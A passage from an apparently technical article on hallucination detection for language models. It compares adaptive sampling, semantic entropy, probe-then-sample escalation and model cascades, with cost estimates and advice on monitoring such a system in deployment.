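The method also uses the probability the model gave to each sampled answer. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning Paris must have a probability of at least 0.9. With two possible meanings, the entropy then can't exceed 0.33, so one sample may be enough. The probabilities also let the method rank answers on which all the samples agree, which semantic entropy normally can't do. It still gives a low score to an error that the model repeats with high probability.

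The preprint reports that the method needed, on average over several question sets, 59% of the usual samples to reach the same AUROC. The abstract of the published version gives 53%. By either figure, five or six samples would match the AUROC of ten. The advantage is largest when samples are few. In a test on trivia questions with Llama 2 7B, where every question got the same number of samples, the method beat discrete semantic entropy by 7 points with two samples and by 3 points with five.

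*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of belief and stopping rule but also changes how the model produces its samples. Ordinary sampling often yields answers with the same meaning. This system finds the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, replaces one with another likely word, and has the model continue from there. It gives the new answer less weight if the replacement was improbable, so that forced variety isn't mistaken for real uncertainty.

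On trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B, their method reached an AUROC of 0.855 with an average of two samples, while semantic entropy scored 0.759 with two and 0.866 with five. When they gave every question the same number of samples, their method's AUROC with two samples fell to 0.798. Many questions about a supplied passage needed only one or two samples, but questions from SimpleQA, which the models mostly got wrong, used nearly the maximum number allowed.

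Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6% with two samples. This appears to be a relative figure, since the average lead over the strongest competitor is about 9 AUROC points. With five samples, the lead is about 5 points.

Their labels also make the task easier for any sampling-based detector. They drew three answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if any of the three was wrong. A model that gives varying answers to a question is likely to fail that test, so the label partly measures the same disagreement as the detector. This matters more when comparing sampling with a probe than when comparing two sampling methods.

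If a system escalates 26% of answers and adaptive sampling needs 59% of the usual samples, the system draws about 15% as many samples as it would if it fully sampled every answer. This estimate is optimistic because the probe selects the doubtful answers, which need the most samples. Adaptive sampling can also take longer, because a system that decides after each sample whether to draw another can't generate them in parallel. Drawing two or three at a time would be a compromise.

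### When escalation doesn't pay

Research on cascades shows more exactly when a second stage helps. In a cascade, a cheap language model answers first, and the system passes the question to a more expensive model if a confidence score is low. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no average improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

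He also derived a formula for the benefit of the score. For two models, the gain in accuracy over escalating the same number of questions at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

G = π₁(1 − π₁)(a₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(a₂ − ½)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the shares of questions that the cheap and the expensive model get right. The score predicts whether the cheap model is right with AUROC a₁, and whether the expensive model is right with AUROC a₂. Suppose the cheap model gets 60% of questions right, the expensive model gets 80% right, and a₁ is 0.9. The gain is 6.4 points if a₂ is 0.7, but only 3.2 points if a₂ is also 0.9. In the second case, the score mostly identifies questions that are hard for both models, so the system pays to escalate questions that the expensive model also gets wrong.

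Bouchard checked this with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the cheap model. As he made the scores depend more on difficulty shared by all the models, the gain over random escalation fell from 5.7 points to 2.0 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA it fell from 3.2 points to −1.8, so escalating questions at random would have been better.

The formula also applies to detectors if "right" means that the detector classifies an answer correctly. Escalating an answer from the probe to sampling helps when the probe misclassifies it and sampling does not. An accuracy probe may give a confidently wrong answer a high risk score, but sampling will probably miss the error, so escalating that answer does harm. A probe with an excellent AUROC can therefore be a poor guide to which answers to sample.

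One remedy is to train the escalation score on the benefit of escalating. In 2023, Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed using the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one as the training target. Bouchard tested this target, and one version gave the largest two-model gains of all nine scores on three benchmarks but the smallest on a fourth. For detectors, the equivalent would be to label each answer by whether sampling corrected the probe's verdict. This requires a training set with correct answers, probe scores and samples, and sampling may rarely correct the probe.

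Bouchard's results also suggest caution about adding a verifier after the probe and sampling. They don't rule it out, because he studied models that answer questions, and the verifier that Xue and colleagues added improved on sampling alone.

Escalating from the probe to a second detector makes no sense if the second detector is weaker, as semantic entropy was on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested.

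Even when escalation lowers the average cost, some users have to wait. In the worked case, 26% of users would wait for ten samples, and the rest would have no extra delay. The system must either hold those answers back or show them and add a warning later. A probe that reads the last token of the question can shorten the wait, because the system can start sampling while the model writes its main answer.

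### From experiments to live systems

A direct test of probe-then-sample would run a probe on every answer, sample only the selected ones, and compare the result with sampling all of them. None of the experiments above does this. Xue and colleagues begin with samples, Xiong and colleagues try to improve answers, and neither detector in *Grounding Probes* uses samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* mentions that its method could work alongside semantic entropy probes but doesn't test the combination.

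These papers don't describe live systems either. Spotify researchers wrote one, and two of the researchers behind *Learning When to Sample* work at the software company Intuit, but both papers report results on public question sets, not on customers' questions. The savings in live use are therefore unknown.

A deployer can do much of the evaluation with data already collected to compare the detectors. If the probe and the sampling method have both scored the same randomly chosen, labelled answers, the deployer can apply each design to the stored scores and count the hallucinations it would have caught, the false alarms it would have raised and the samples it would have used. These counts reflect the real overlap between the detectors, so the deployer doesn't have to assume they are independent. The final check again needs fresh answers, because a design with three thresholds can fit chance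 patterns in a small sample.

Once the system is running, people should check a random selection of the answers the probe passes. Otherwise the deployer sees only the errors among escalated answers and can't tell if the probe starts to miss more. In the worked case, if the model gives 10,000 answers a day, checking 1% of the passed answers means reading 74 a day, of which about two will be wrong. A month of checks would find about 60 missed errors, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. Repeated sampling can't replace these checks, because it would also pass the confidently wrong answers.

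A rise in the share of answers that the system escalates is a useful warning sign and can be measured without labels. If a new topic raised the probe's false positive rate from 20% to 40%, that share would rise from 26% to 44%, and the sampling cost for 10,000 answers would rise from $52 to $88. A deployer with a fixed budget could cap the number of samples, but should then treat the doubtful answers it does not sample as flagged rather than cleared.
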